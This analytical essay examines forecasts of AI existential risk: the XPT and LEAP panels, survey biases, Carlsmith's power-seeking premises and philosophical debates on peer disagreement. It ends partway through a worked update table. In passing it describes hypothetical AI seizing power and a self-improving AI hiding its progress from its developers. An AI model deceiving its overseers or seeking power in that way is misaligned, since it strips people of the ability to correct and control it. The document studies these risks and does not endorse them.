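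The Unjournal, an organisation that arranges public reviews of research, raised this problem in 2024. It published two reviews of the working paper, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2*. In its summary of them, it asked whether the organisers had adequately considered bias from dropout and whether their choice of experts was reasonable. *Deep Analysis*, an AI-written comparison of the working paper with the 2025 journal version, found that the journal version has no formal analysis of dropout bias and discusses dropout less than the working paper did.

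### Two panels of experts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that LEAP's organisers picked their 339 experts instead of advertising for people interested in existential risk. The panels also answered almost four years apart, so the difference in recruitment cannot explain the whole gap between the XPT's 12% and LEAP's 5%. But the passage of time should arguably have pushed the later figure up, because AI advanced faster between 2022 and 2026 than the XPT's participants expected, and LEAP's experts give higher risks when they assume rapid progress. Four years of living with chatbots may also have reassured people, or the XPT's long debates may have led its experts to take the danger more seriously than an hour's survey would.

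The two panels' medians for 2030 were almost the same. The panels differ about the decades after that, for which nobody has data. A person's general outlook has the most influence on forecasts for those decades, and an AI expert's knowledge of current systems is least useful for them.

### Researchers who did not reply

The survey by Grace and colleagues avoided one of these problems by inviting people who had published at leading AI venues, whether or not they cared about existential risk. But about 85% of them did not reply.

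Of the respondents who got the general question about extinction or disempowerment, 47% gave a probability of 10% or more. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7%, if all the researchers who didn't respond would have answered below 10%, to 92%, if all of them would have answered 10% or above. Neither extreme is likely. If nonrespondents were half as likely as respondents to give 10% or more, the share would be 27%, or about a quarter of AI researchers rather than "nearly half".

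The 2022 round had the same weakness and fewer respondents. It got replies from 738 people, 17% of those invited, and its two questions about human extinction got only 149 and 162 answers.

Non-response makes the survey figures less certain, and it is unclear which way to correct them. Critics usually assume that worried people are more likely to answer, which would make the published figures too high. This is plausible, since researchers who think the subject is nonsense may not respond. But the figures could also be too low if people building the most advanced systems, who may have seen more to worry them, are too busy for surveys.

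### Percentages and odds

The organisers of the XPT also surveyed 912 college graduates who did not take part in the tournament. When asked for percentages, they gave median estimates for human extinction by 2100 of 5% from any cause and 2% from AI.

In a follow-up survey, the organisers asked people from the same sample the question in a different format. They first showed respondents ten probabilities written as odds, including a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning over a lifetime, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States. Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median estimate was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. These were lower than the earlier estimates by factors of 750,000 and 600,000, although nobody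 had told the respondents anything new about AI or any other danger.

The organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which change caused the difference. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is "possible, but extremely unlikely" will probably write 1% or 2% when asked for a percentage, because smaller percentages look odd. The same person, having just read the odds of being struck by lightning or of a newborn becoming president, will probably write odds of one in several million. In both cases the respondent is expressing a feeling with a number that looks small on the scale provided.

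There is reason to doubt the lower answers. The XPT's forecasters, who had the geological record to go on, put the risk of extinction from natural causes alone at about 1 in 25,000. The public's 1 in 15 million is 600 times smaller, even though it is supposed to cover every cause, including natural ones such as asteroids. If the natural risk is anywhere near 1 in 25,000, the odds format produced answers that were far too low.

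AI made up a similar share of the public's total risk estimate in both formats, two fifths when respondents answered in percentages and half when they answered in odds. They seem to have had a fairly steady sense of how AI compared with other dangers but almost no sense of how large any of the dangers were. If forecasters are at all like this, their rankings of risks deserve more trust than their probability estimates.

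Superforecasters and experts are probably less suggestible than the public. Superforecasters work with probabilities all the time, most of the experts had thought about these risks before, and both groups were willing to write tiny percentages for natural extinction. But the organisers tested the odds format only on the public, whose answers shifted by a factor of 750,000. Even a much weaker effect could matter for the other two groups. If switching to odds lowered the experts' answers by a factor of eight and left the superforecasters' unchanged, the gap between them on AI extinction would disappear.

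The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people mostly treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. Forecasters who spend months on human extinction and AI researchers who are asked about it in a survey are both in the second situation, which would make both groups' figures too high. The Unjournal asks in its summary what the best methods for such rare events would be, and whether participants stayed close to the earlier estimates that the organisers had shown them.

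The people who run a survey can be misled by its wording, as can those who answer it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* covered a question that asked panelists to predict other people's later judgements. Readers noticed an error in how the report handled this question, and the Institute revised both the report and the post.

### What a median leaves out

If five people estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10% and 60%, the median is 1% and the mean is about 14%. If the two highest estimates were 1.5% and 2% instead, the median would still be 1%, but the mean would fall to about 1%. The median therefore doesn't show whether a minority of the group is much more worried than the rest.

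The XPT needed some protection against careless answers, since a few participants later described teammates who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. But using a median limits the influence of a well-informed 60% as much as that of a careless one. When the median is close to zero, forecasts can be far above it but only slightly below it, so it mainly obscures how high some forecasts are. Shendruk notes that in nearly every group in the XPT, the answers on AI extinction ranged from 0% to about 75%.

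The same poll can also suggest that Americans dismiss the danger from AI or that they take it very seriously, depending on which statistic a writer cites. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1% and the median was about 15%. That median is more than seven times the 2% that the XPT's college graduates gave for the same outcome.

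The confidence intervals around the medians in the XPT reports are easy to misread. They show how precisely the survey measured the median forecaster's opinion. If a thousand people all answered 5%, the interval would have zero width, even if they were all guessing. The Unjournal's summary includes the complaint that the intervals do not capture the uncertainty properly, and according to *Deep Analysis*, the journal version kept the same method.

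The XPT's definitions left out an AI takeover without mass death, so its answers can't show how likely the forecasters thought that outcome was. A forecaster's reasons for doubting extinction may have no bearing on whether people stay in charge. For example, a forecaster might think that AI systems could take over every government and army and still have no reason to hunt down people in remote villages.

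### Are the numbers too poorly grounded to use?

Some critics think better sampling and better questions would not help, because nobody has the knowledge needed to estimate this kind of probability. Shendruk quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote in 2024 that forecasters of AI extinction lack "any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. Shendruk contrasts their forecasts with rain forecasts, which use physics and centuries of records, and with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which use a hundred years of safety data. AI has never caused an extinction, so forecasters have nothing similar to use, and only their reputations support their numbers.

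The historical record offers little help in estimating the risk of human extinction from any cause. ÓhÉigeartaigh observes in *Extinction of the human species* that extinction would require events that have been very improbable in the past or have never happened.

The objection doesn't apply to all forecasting. Narayanan co-wrote *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, in which the median expert expects AI to use 7% of American electricity by 2030. In a few years, anyone will be able to check that figure and learn how good the panel is at such questions, which isn't possible with a forecast of extinction by 2100.

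In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability mixes up randomness with ignorance. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) If someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, they know that at least one side has a star, so what Lohn calls the *Belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6. If asked for a single probability, the same person might say 1/3, because one of the three sides they saw has a star. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures their ignorance, which the single probability doesn't show.

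Lohn suggests that experts divide 100% among their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. The probability is then the share for a catastrophe divided by the total of the shares for and against. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction could come from a forecaster with no ignorance, who puts 0.38% on extinction and 99.62% against it, or from one who is 99% ignorant and divides the remaining 1% in the same proportion. The Plausibility of extinction, which is the share for it plus the share for ignorance, is 0.38% for the confident forecaster and 99% for the ignorant one. Only the confident forecaster's view is much of a reason for optimism, and the published median does not distinguish between the two.

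Lohn applies the same arithmetic to two groups from the Institute's 2023 follow-up study, which estimated the risk at 0.1% and 25%. Both could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptical group were half ignorant and the worried group almost entirely so. They would then disagree about how strong the evidence for safety is. Real forecasters may not think this way, and Lohn concedes that Belief and Plausibility are also attempts to "quantify the unknowable". Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is.

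Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks what purpose the numbers serve. Tetlock's method for making pundits accountable was to define an event precisely, set a deadline and wait, which is of little use when the event is human extinction. Harford also doubts that an accurate number would be enough. He retells the story of planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their total might have been exactly right, but they had not considered that people would want the power in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the chance of an AI catastrophe was 2% would still not know whether to worry about engineered viruses, infrastructure failures or systems that escape human control.

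Karger replies that people who make decisions about AI rely on forecasts whether or not they state them. He told Rodriguez and Harris that participants in congressional hearings and policy workshops assume the risk is large enough to matter, but seldom say how large they think it is. Published forecasts give them a starting point for debate, since a reader can argue that the forecasters are too worried or have missed something important. Karger compares this with economists' expectations of inflation, which surveys have tracked since the 1960s. The comparison is too favorable to the extinction forecasts, because inflation forecasts can be checked within months. But he doesn't claim that the XPT's numbers are accurate. He says that researchers don't yet know how to get good answers about events this improbable, and that the true risk could be higher or lower.

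Refusing to put a number on the risk of an AI catastrophe doesn't avoid the issue, because a vote on a safety rule can still imply one. Suppose a proposed rule would cut the risk by a tenth, and everyone agrees that saving a million lives would justify its cost. A catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, so the rule is worth having if the risk is above 1.25%. A legislator who weighs the rule this way and votes against it, while insisting that nobody can estimate the danger, has acted as if the risk were below 1.25%. A rough estimate may be enough to make the decision. The superforecasters' 2.13%, LEAP's 5% and the XPT experts' 12% are all above 1.25%, so a legislator who trusted any of them could support the rule without deciding which was best.

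Karger is right that people need some way to state how far apart they are, though as Narayanan and Kapoor rightly object, putting their views in percentages does not turn them into knowledge. That objection applies equally to high and low forecasts. If the 12% is a hunch, so are the 2.13% and the 0.38%, and a reader who dismisses an AI researcher's "more than 10%" for lack of data cannot consistently take comfort from a superforecaster's "less than 1%".

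Shendruk comes close to doing this. After arguing that the numbers mean nothing, Shendruk calls talk of extinction a distraction from the harm AI is already doing, of which the AI Incident Database has recorded more than 1,600 cases. Those cases deserve attention, but whether talk of extinction is a distraction from them depends on how likely extinction is, which Shendruk says nobody can know. Someone might answer that an unprecedented event deserves a low probability until there is good evidence for it, but that is an argument about base rates and needs its own defence.

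## What reasons do the low forecasters give?

Most XPT participants gave reasons for their low forecasts beyond the fact that human extinction has never happened before. Rose Hadshar collected the passages on AI from the team rationales in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute. The post quotes nine teams, and six arguments for low forecasts come from more than one team.

| Argument for a low forecast | Kind of claim | Teams quoted |
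|---|---|---|
| Killing nearly everyone is very hard, and many people live in remote places | Physical difficulty | 7 |
| Deep learning may not lead to general AI | AI progress | 5 |
| Past predictions of advanced AI failed | Base rate | 4 |
| People will not give AI control of critical systems | Society's response | 4 |
| States and ordinary people would fight back | Society's response | 2 |
| Regulation will limit the danger | Society's response | 2 |

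Hadshar chose which passages to quote, so teams not listed for an argument may also have used it. Still, all nine teams appear in at least one of the top two rows. Some forecasters also distrusted long theoretical arguments in general, a reason Hadshar doesn't list separately.

The team summaries leave out some of what individual members thought. One participant quoted in the comments on the post remembered a teammate saying that humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world.

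### Doubts about AI progress

In 2022 the most impressive AI systems came from deep learning, in which a large network of simple units is adjusted to fit data. Members of five teams doubted that bigger networks would ever become general AI, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. Team 340 expected general AI to need at least one scientific breakthrough, probably a few, and thought the timing of breakthroughs was extremely hard to predict. Some members of team 341 thought researchers would first have to understand the human mind much better.

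Team 344 recorded a strong reply to the view that general AI was far off. The systems of 2022 could write code, solve mathematics problems and draw pictures from a description, which most researchers ten years earlier would have thought very unlikely by then. After so many surprises, a person needed great confidence in their own theory of intelligence to be sure of that view.

The complaint about hype is a base-rate argument, because enthusiasts have promised general AI before and it did not come. Team 336 cited the futurist Ray Kurzweil's bold predictions. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, said in remarks quoted beneath Hadshar's post that many of the other superforecasters saw recent progress as the same kind of hype. He found this understandable, since anyone following the headlines would have seen AI described as about thirty years away for 75 years. His main success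 in changing minds was with a teammate who couldn't see how an AI could ever understand causes. The teammate became less sure of this objection after McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causation.

Against this, team 344 cited a tournament on the forecasting platform Hypermind, where forecasters had underestimated AI's progress on most benchmarks and overestimated it on the only one that had much to do with safety. Kurzweil's failures show only that enthusiasts expected too much progress, and the Hypermind results suggest that careful forecasters in 2022 were expecting too little.

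Two members of Team 342 also wanted to give little weight to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that AI could destroy humanity, because they found him overconfident and often wrong. A long argument with many uncertain steps usually fails somewhere, so a forecaster can reasonably doubt it without finding the faulty step. But the same doubt applies to any long argument for safety, such as the argument that governments will notice the danger in time, agree on rules and then enforce them on every developer.

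### The difficulty of killing everyone

Seven teams argued that an AI would find it very hard to kill nearly everyone. The XPT defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Team 344 pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand, twice that threshold, live in tribes without outside contact. Team 343 compared these people to raccoons, which humans have no reason to exterminate because raccoons threaten nobody. Team 342 argued that humanity would survive the worst biological weapon if a single isolated tribe escaped, but this goes too far, because the tournament would have counted a surviving tribe of a few hundred as extinction.

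Remoteness protects people only from an AI that has to hunt them down. Team 338 imagined an AI that lowers the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, without regard for the life that depends on it. Team 343 described one that cools the planet because computers run better in the cold. In either case, a village in Papua New Guinea would be no safer than London. Both scenarios require an AI powerful enough to remake the Earth, and a forecaster can reasonably doubt that one will exist by 2100.

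This was the most common argument, but it explains little of the gap between superforecasters and experts, which comes mostly from their disagreement about catastrophe. An AI could kill a tenth of humanity without reaching people in remote places such as the Sahara. A few forecasters extended the argument to this lower threshold. Team 343 doubted that anyone, however intelligent, could design, build and spread a pathogen that deadly, because the work would require extensive laboratory experiments. This supports the superforecasters' 2.13% forecast for catastrophe better than the difficulty of reaching remote tribes does.

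Raccoons also have no say in how humans run the world, which makes the comparison less comforting. Team 337 similarly argued that an AI interested in human affairs would probably want "to control and not destroy" people, who might be useful to it.

### What people would do about it

The arguments about society's response apply to catastrophe as well as extinction. They are also closer to the political questions on which superforecasters became known for their accuracy.

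Team 336 gave the most detailed account of how states would fight back. To do without humans, an AI would first need its own chip factories, mines and robots. While it tried to get them, the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel or Pakistan could attack. But they would have to notice the threat in time. Team 341 described a hypothetical military computer virus that learns to improve itself and hides its progress from its developers, and team 338 warned that humans may not act fast enough once a system is out of control.

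Team 344 argued that nobody has a reason to let AI control nuclear weapons, because the delays built into nuclear war would make an AI's speed useless and a misread sensor could start a war. Some members of team 338 were sure that a human would always stay "in the loop". Others on the team replied that armed forces already want to decide faster how to respond to a suspected nuclear attack, and may wrongly conclude that an AI would make fewer mistakes. Team 339 thought people would gradually give up control of important systems because doing so was efficient and convenient.

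The optimists in team 337 expected regulation to develop if AI became a risk, but the team's pessimists did not think regulation was possible. One forecaster on the team suggested that people are too worried about car accidents and cancer to prepare for such a strange collective danger. Team 341 said that "all it takes is one careless actor". This may be the most serious objection to relying on regulation, because rules could fail even if they bound nearly every developer.

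### If general AI arrives by 2070

The rationales mix doubts about when general AI will come with doubts about how dangerous it would be. A survey after the tournament separated the two. The organisers asked participants to assume that general AI exists by 2070, defining it as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the world as much. On that assumption, Hadshar reports, the superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures are lower than the tournament's 0.38% and 3% because they cover only the people who answered the survey.)

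The median superforecaster in that survey gave general AI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. If one person held both views, this possibility would contribute 0.13 percentage points (13% of 1%) to their estimate of total risk. Over half of the 0.225% would then come from a scenario they thought unlikely.

Different expectations about when general AI will arrive explain only a small part of the disagreement between the groups. The experts' estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone by 2100 was about nine times the superforecasters', and it was still about six times as high when both groups assumed that general AI would exist. Only 23 experts answered, so their figures are rough.

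They disagreed much less about the longer run. With the deadline moved to 2200, the superforecasters' estimate rose to 3% and the experts' to 7%. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 follow-up study found the same pattern more strongly. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that the study's sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, slightly more than the worried group's 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction and the loss of half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. The sceptics were therefore optimistic about this century largely because they expected the worst dangers to take longer to arrive.

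### Where superforecasters left Carlsmith's argument

Joe Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote a report dividing the case for AI risk into six premises. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform humans at important tasks, make plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power would do for them. Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, to have a group of them estimate the probability of each premise.

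Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of whom the company classed as AI experts, reviewed the report individually in September 2022. They then debated the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform. Everyone could update their forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) compares the results with the original report. Each premise below assumes that the ones above it are true, and all have a deadline of 2070.

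| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, Sept 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
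| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the steps leading up to the deployment of a dangerous system. Their May medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Their medians for the remaining premises, which run from deployment to catastrophe, multiply to 0.5%, compared with Carlsmith's 25%. They accepted that powerful AI was coming and would probably be hard to make safe. But they thought it much less likely than Carlsmith did that unsafe systems would do enormous damage, and even less likely that humans would never recover control. Of the XPT's arguments, those about society's response fit this pattern best.

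They also gave only a 40% chance that a permanent loss of power by nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards that as largely an ethical question, on which a forecasting record counts for little. A reader who is sure it would be a catastrophe can drop this last premise. Multiplying the probabilities of the other five gives 0.5%, compared with 0.2% for all six.

Neither product matches the 1% that the superforecasters gave when asked directly for the overall probability. Some mismatch is normal, because medians for separate premises can come from different people. But the product of the six medians fell from 0.9% to 0.2% between September and May, while the direct estimate rose from 0.3% to 1%, so the superforecasters evidently did not calculate the overall figure from the premises.

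The superforecasters also disagreed with one another. In the first round, five of the 21 put the overall risk at 5% or more, at least as high as Carlsmith's estimate, and the highest answer was 15%. Several put it at practically zero, and one could not choose between 20% and "around 0%".

Carlsmith had earlier put nearly the same questions to other reviewers. The highest estimates he received, like the low ones, depended on untested predictions about how society would respond. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gave 65% and thought there were many ways for the world to get no useful warning. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave at least 77% and thought people would respond badly even if they were warned.

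### Which reasons have lasted

Of these reasons, doubts about deep learning have held up worst since 2022. LEAP's superforecasters gave an 80% chance of general AI by 2100 and a median date of 2047, which together imply roughly a 40% chance by 2047. After the XPT, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance by 2070. The definitions differ, since LEAP's covers only non-physical work, but that probably doesn't explain such a large change. The argument from past hype has also weakened, because AI has advanced faster than the XPT's forecasters expected.

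A forecaster who gives up this argument should raise a low estimate of extinction, but not by much. A typical superforecaster of 2022 who became certain of general AI by 2070 would have raised their estimate from 0.225% to about 1%. If general AI came in the 2040s, there would be more time for things to go wrong before 2100, so the figure might be somewhat higher. Anyone who still gives a very low number has to rely mostly on how physically difficult a catastrophe would be or on how society would respond.

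Forecasters' current expectations also seem to weaken the claim that people will not hand critical systems to AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the smaller AI disasters that forecasters expected in LEAP's ninth wave were mostly cyberattacks and infrastructure errors, followed by failures of autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Most of these disasters could happen only if people had already let AI into power grids or armies. But several XPT teams were thinking of giving an AI control of nuclear weapons, which would go much further.

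In the 2026 rationales, some LEAP forecasters still expected society to respond, counting on smaller disasters to bring protective rules. The Institute doesn't mention doubts about deep learning in its summary, but many of its questions specified how fast to assume AI would progress, so forecasters had little reason to argue about the pace. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and the public less time to adapt.

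Governments and companies have begun to act, but the evidence is mixed. Some forecasters took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived and that governments would soon step in. Others thought voluntary restraint would replace government action. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It acted without waiting for a catastrophe, but only after the company had released both models. The order shows that a government can restrict an AI system quickly, but regaining control of a system that resists is much harder.

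No event has yet tested whether an AI could kill a tenth of humanity, but the hope that a smaller disaster will lead to protective rules may be tested much sooner. If a disaster on the scale of 50 deaths or $100 billion occurs by 2050, LEAP's experts and superforecasters both give a one-in-four chance that it will happen by 2031.

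## Does a forecast add evidence once its reasons are known?

A reader who has studied the XPT rationales and the opposing arguments might put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, then learn that the superforecasters' median was 2.13%. The reader's estimate already takes into account the reasons behind that median, so it isn't obvious that learning the median should change the estimate.

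Philosophers describe this situation with the idea of *screening off*. Let H be the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, A the arguments and facts the reader has studied, and F the fact that the panel's median was very low. On its own, F is evidence against H, since someone who had heard nothing else about AI would probably lower their estimate on learning it. But A screens off F if

P(H | A, F) = P(H | A)

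The vertical bar means "given". When the equation holds, H is as probable given the arguments and the forecast as it is given the arguments alone, so the forecast adds no evidence about H.

In *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (2009), Brian Weatherson gives the example of a detective who looks for a suspect's fingerprints at a crime scene. Prints are evidence of guilt because they suggest the suspect was there. If the detective already knows the suspect was there when the crime happened, finding prints makes guilt no more likely.

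### Why the forecast might add nothing

The superforecasters of 2022 could base their forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100 only on evidence available at the time, such as what AI systems could do and how governments had handled earlier dangers. A reader who has studied the same evidence learns no new fact about AI from their conclusions. Peter McCluskey, one of the XPT's superforecasters, wrote afterwards that he had seen little sign that either the superforecasters or the experts knew much about the subject that he did not.

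This reasoning works for a reader who makes perfect use of the evidence. But even a person who has read everything can only estimate P(H | A), the probability that the arguments support, and that estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten. When two accountants add up the same column of figures and get different totals, both learn that somebody made a mistake. A reader can likewise learn from a forecast that they may have misjudged the arguments, even if the forecaster knows nothing new about AI.

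### How the forecast might still add something

A forecaster might know facts that the reader does not. This is unlikely for superforecasters, whom the organisers recruited for their general skill. It is more likely for staff at AI companies, who may have seen unpublished results. But private knowledge adds evidence only if it affected the forecast, and in the XPT it could be hard to share. One participant, a biology expert, had information suggesting that engineered organisms were more dangerous than superforecasters thought. The expert later said that the tournament's policy on hazardous information was part of the reason for failing to persuade them.

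Forecasters may also have reasons that they never wrote down or could not put into words. Joe Carlsmith, whose six premises superforecasters had reviewed, raises this possibility in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* and asks how much of the signal in their numbers a reader should expect to find in their written arguments. An unstated reason deserves weight if it comes from experience with similar cases whose outcomes the forecaster later learned, as when a mechanic recognizes a fault by an engine's sound. Nobody has such experience with AI catastrophes, but superforecasters have it with governments and political crises. They also differed most from Carlsmith on whether society would contain a dangerous AI, so if their numbers reflect an insight that they never wrote down, it is probably about containment.

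Two people can agree on every consideration and still give probabilities that differ tenfold, because they weigh the considerations differently. Carlsmith thinks this may explain much of the disagreement, and that successful forecasters may have their greatest advantage in weighing considerations. To matter here, that advantage would have to carry over from questions that close within a year to one about 2100. It also wouldn't help much with ethical questions, such as whether a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe.

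Finally, the forecast can serve as a check on the reader's own reasoning. Weatherson discusses a case from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor diagnoses a patient and then learns from a nurse that the doctor has been awake for 36 hours. The nurse has said nothing about the patient's illness, but Christensen thinks the doctor should be less confident until they have rechecked the diagnosis. A reader who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and learns that a careful panel estimated about 2% has a similar reason to recheck the arguments. The check is more useful if the panel is unlikely to share the reader's mistakes. Superforecasters would be a good check for someone whose friends all work on AI safety, but a poor one for someone who already shares their distrust of predictions about the end of the world.

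### Moving toward equally reliable judges

Philosophers disagree about what people should do when someone equally capable looks at the same evidence and reaches a different conclusion. Matheson, in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, defines two people as *epistemic peers* on a question if they are in an equally good position to judge it, and so equally likely to be right. On the conciliatory view, each should move toward the other's opinion. The strictest version, the equal weight view, requires them to meet in the middle. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, compares peers to two thermometers that have been equally reliable in the past. If one reads 68 degrees and the other 72, owning the first is no reason to trust it more.

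Adam Elga, who defends the equal weight view, argues that people must decide how far to trust an adviser before thinking through the disputed question. Otherwise they could count each disagreement as evidence that the adviser is a poor judge. After enough disagreements, they would be convinced that they were the better judge without ever having checked who was right.

If the reader at 10% counts the superforecasters' median of 2.13% as the view of one peer, the midpoint is about 6.1%. But the XPT's AI experts gave 12% on the same question. By mid-2025 the two groups had done about equally well overall on 38 near-term questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. If the reader counts the experts as a third peer, the average is 8.0%. So a conciliatory reader who has heard from both groups should move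 down only a little. Moving toward the superforecasters alone requires a reason to think them better judges of this question than the experts, which the equal weight view doesn't provide.

The result also depends on how the reader averages. The simple average of 10% and 2.13% is 6.1%, but taking the geometric mean of the odds, which many forecasters prefer for small probabilities, gives 4.7%. If each XPT participant counts as a separate peer, the reader is one of 170 and should more or less adopt the group's view, but only if the participants reached their forecasts independently.

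### Keeping the arguments in the count

Kelly objects that, on the equal weight view, the evidence itself no longer affects what two peers should believe once they have exchanged opinions. Suppose two people with the same evidence give a claim 80% and 20%, and the evidence supports 20%. On this view both should move to 50%, so the person who read the evidence correctly has to change as much as the one who misread it. Kelly also thinks the view makes it too easy to become reasonable. If the evidence supports 30% and two peers misread it as 70% and 90%, they would count as reasonable after averaging their estimates to 80%.

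Under Kelly's alternative, the *total evidence view*, people should count both the original evidence and others' judgments of it. He describes a mathematician who shows a valid proof to colleagues, each of whom independently declares it unsound. The mathematician should become less confident, even though the proof is correct. Still, a valid proof is very strong evidence, and one colleague's doubt should not cancel it. In other cases the evidence is so clear that a peer's opinion hardly counts. If friends split a restaurant bill and one says each person owes $450, more than the whole bill, the others can ignore that answer.

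The arguments about AI catastrophe are less clear than a proof or a restaurant bill. They are long and depend on guesses about machines and governments decades from now, and careful people read them differently. On Kelly's view, this is a reason to give other people's judgements fairly large weight, but his requirement of independence limits that weight. A thousand people who learned their opinion from one teacher provide little more evidence than the teacher alone, and the XPT's forecasters worked in teams.

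Some of the forecasters' reasoning is still clear enough for a reader to reject. One XPT team claimed that a single surviving tribe would prevent extinction, but this contradicted the tournament's definition of extinction, so a reader can ignore it. It would be circular, though, to decide that superforecasters are bad judges of AI because their forecasts were low, just as it would be to dismiss the worried experts because theirs were high.

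A practical drawback of Kelly's view is that people who have read the evidence correctly should change their opinions less, but they can't be sure they have read it correctly. Kelly accepts this, which is why he thinks even someone who got it right should move a little. Stewart Cohen responds to Kelly in *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* and still holds that equal weight, or something close to it, has to be correct. *More hope for conciliationism* describes the underlying puzzle, which is that people seem to ignore the evidence for their first opinion if they move toward their peer, and seem to ignore the sign that they may have misjudged that evidence if they don't.

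### Do judgements replace the evidence behind them?

Weatherson considers someone who studies a body of evidence and concludes that a claim is true. They now have the evidence and also know that a generally sensible person, themselves, has judged the claim true. They shouldn't count both at full strength, because the judgement came from the evidence. One solution is to count only the judgement and not the evidence behind it. Weatherson calls this idea "Judgments Screen Evidence" and argues that the equal weight view depends on it. If the evidence still counts, two peers' opposed judgements may cancel out, but the evidence can favour one side.

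Weatherson rejects the idea that a person's judgement replaces the evidence behind it, partly because it leads to an infinite regress. Any further judgement the person bases on the first should then replace the first, a third should replace the second, and so on, leaving the person with no evidence at all. Weatherson sees no good reason to stop the replacing after the first step rather than one step earlier, with the evidence itself.

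A reader who abandons the arguments and adopts 2.13% lets the panel's judgement replace the evidence in this way. This risks the same regress, because the reader has also judged that the panel is worth trusting, and would have to let that judgement replace the panel's number.

Weatherson accepts, however, that the judgement of a rational, well-informed person can be evidence for somebody else, so it would be a mistake to cite him as showing that forecasts count for nothing. He mainly argues against the claim that judgements screen off evidence, and refuting that claim does not prove the reverse, that evidence screens off judgements. In the case of AI, his argument supports still giving weight to the 10% reading after learning the forecast, but it doesn't show how far the reader should then move.

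Weatherson also separates what people should believe from what they should do. In one of his examples, a doctor thinks a drug will probably help a patient but could run tests to rule out harm. The doctor is 12 hours into a shift and knows that doctors tend to be too cautious by then. Weatherson thinks skipping the tests for that reason would be terrible medicine. By the same logic, someone who favours safety testing of AI systems should not drop it merely because a panel's low forecast is evidence that they worry too much. The example works because the tests are a small burden compared with the possible harm. If a precaution were very burdensome, the doctor would have to weigh the probabilities.

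### A worked update

None of these views settles by itself how far a reader at 10% should move. For that the reader needs a likelihood ratio, and it has to take into account what they already know:

new odds = old odds × P(F | A, H) / P(F | A, not H)

The ratio compares worlds where an AI catastrophe is coming with worlds where it isn't, given the same public arguments in 2022. The superforecasters read the same papers and heard the same debates in both, so their forecasts can differ between the two only if they notice something the reader missed. The ratio should therefore be closer to 1 for a reader who knows the arguments than for one who has heard only the number.

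The table shows three cases for a reader who starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The probabilities of a low panel forecast are invented. The last column gives the estimate the reader should have reached if the panel's forecast had not been low.

| Likelihood ratio | Panel is low if a catastrophe is coming | Panel is low if none is coming | Reader's new estimate | Estimate if the panel had not been low |
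|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 45% | 90% | 5.3% | 38% |
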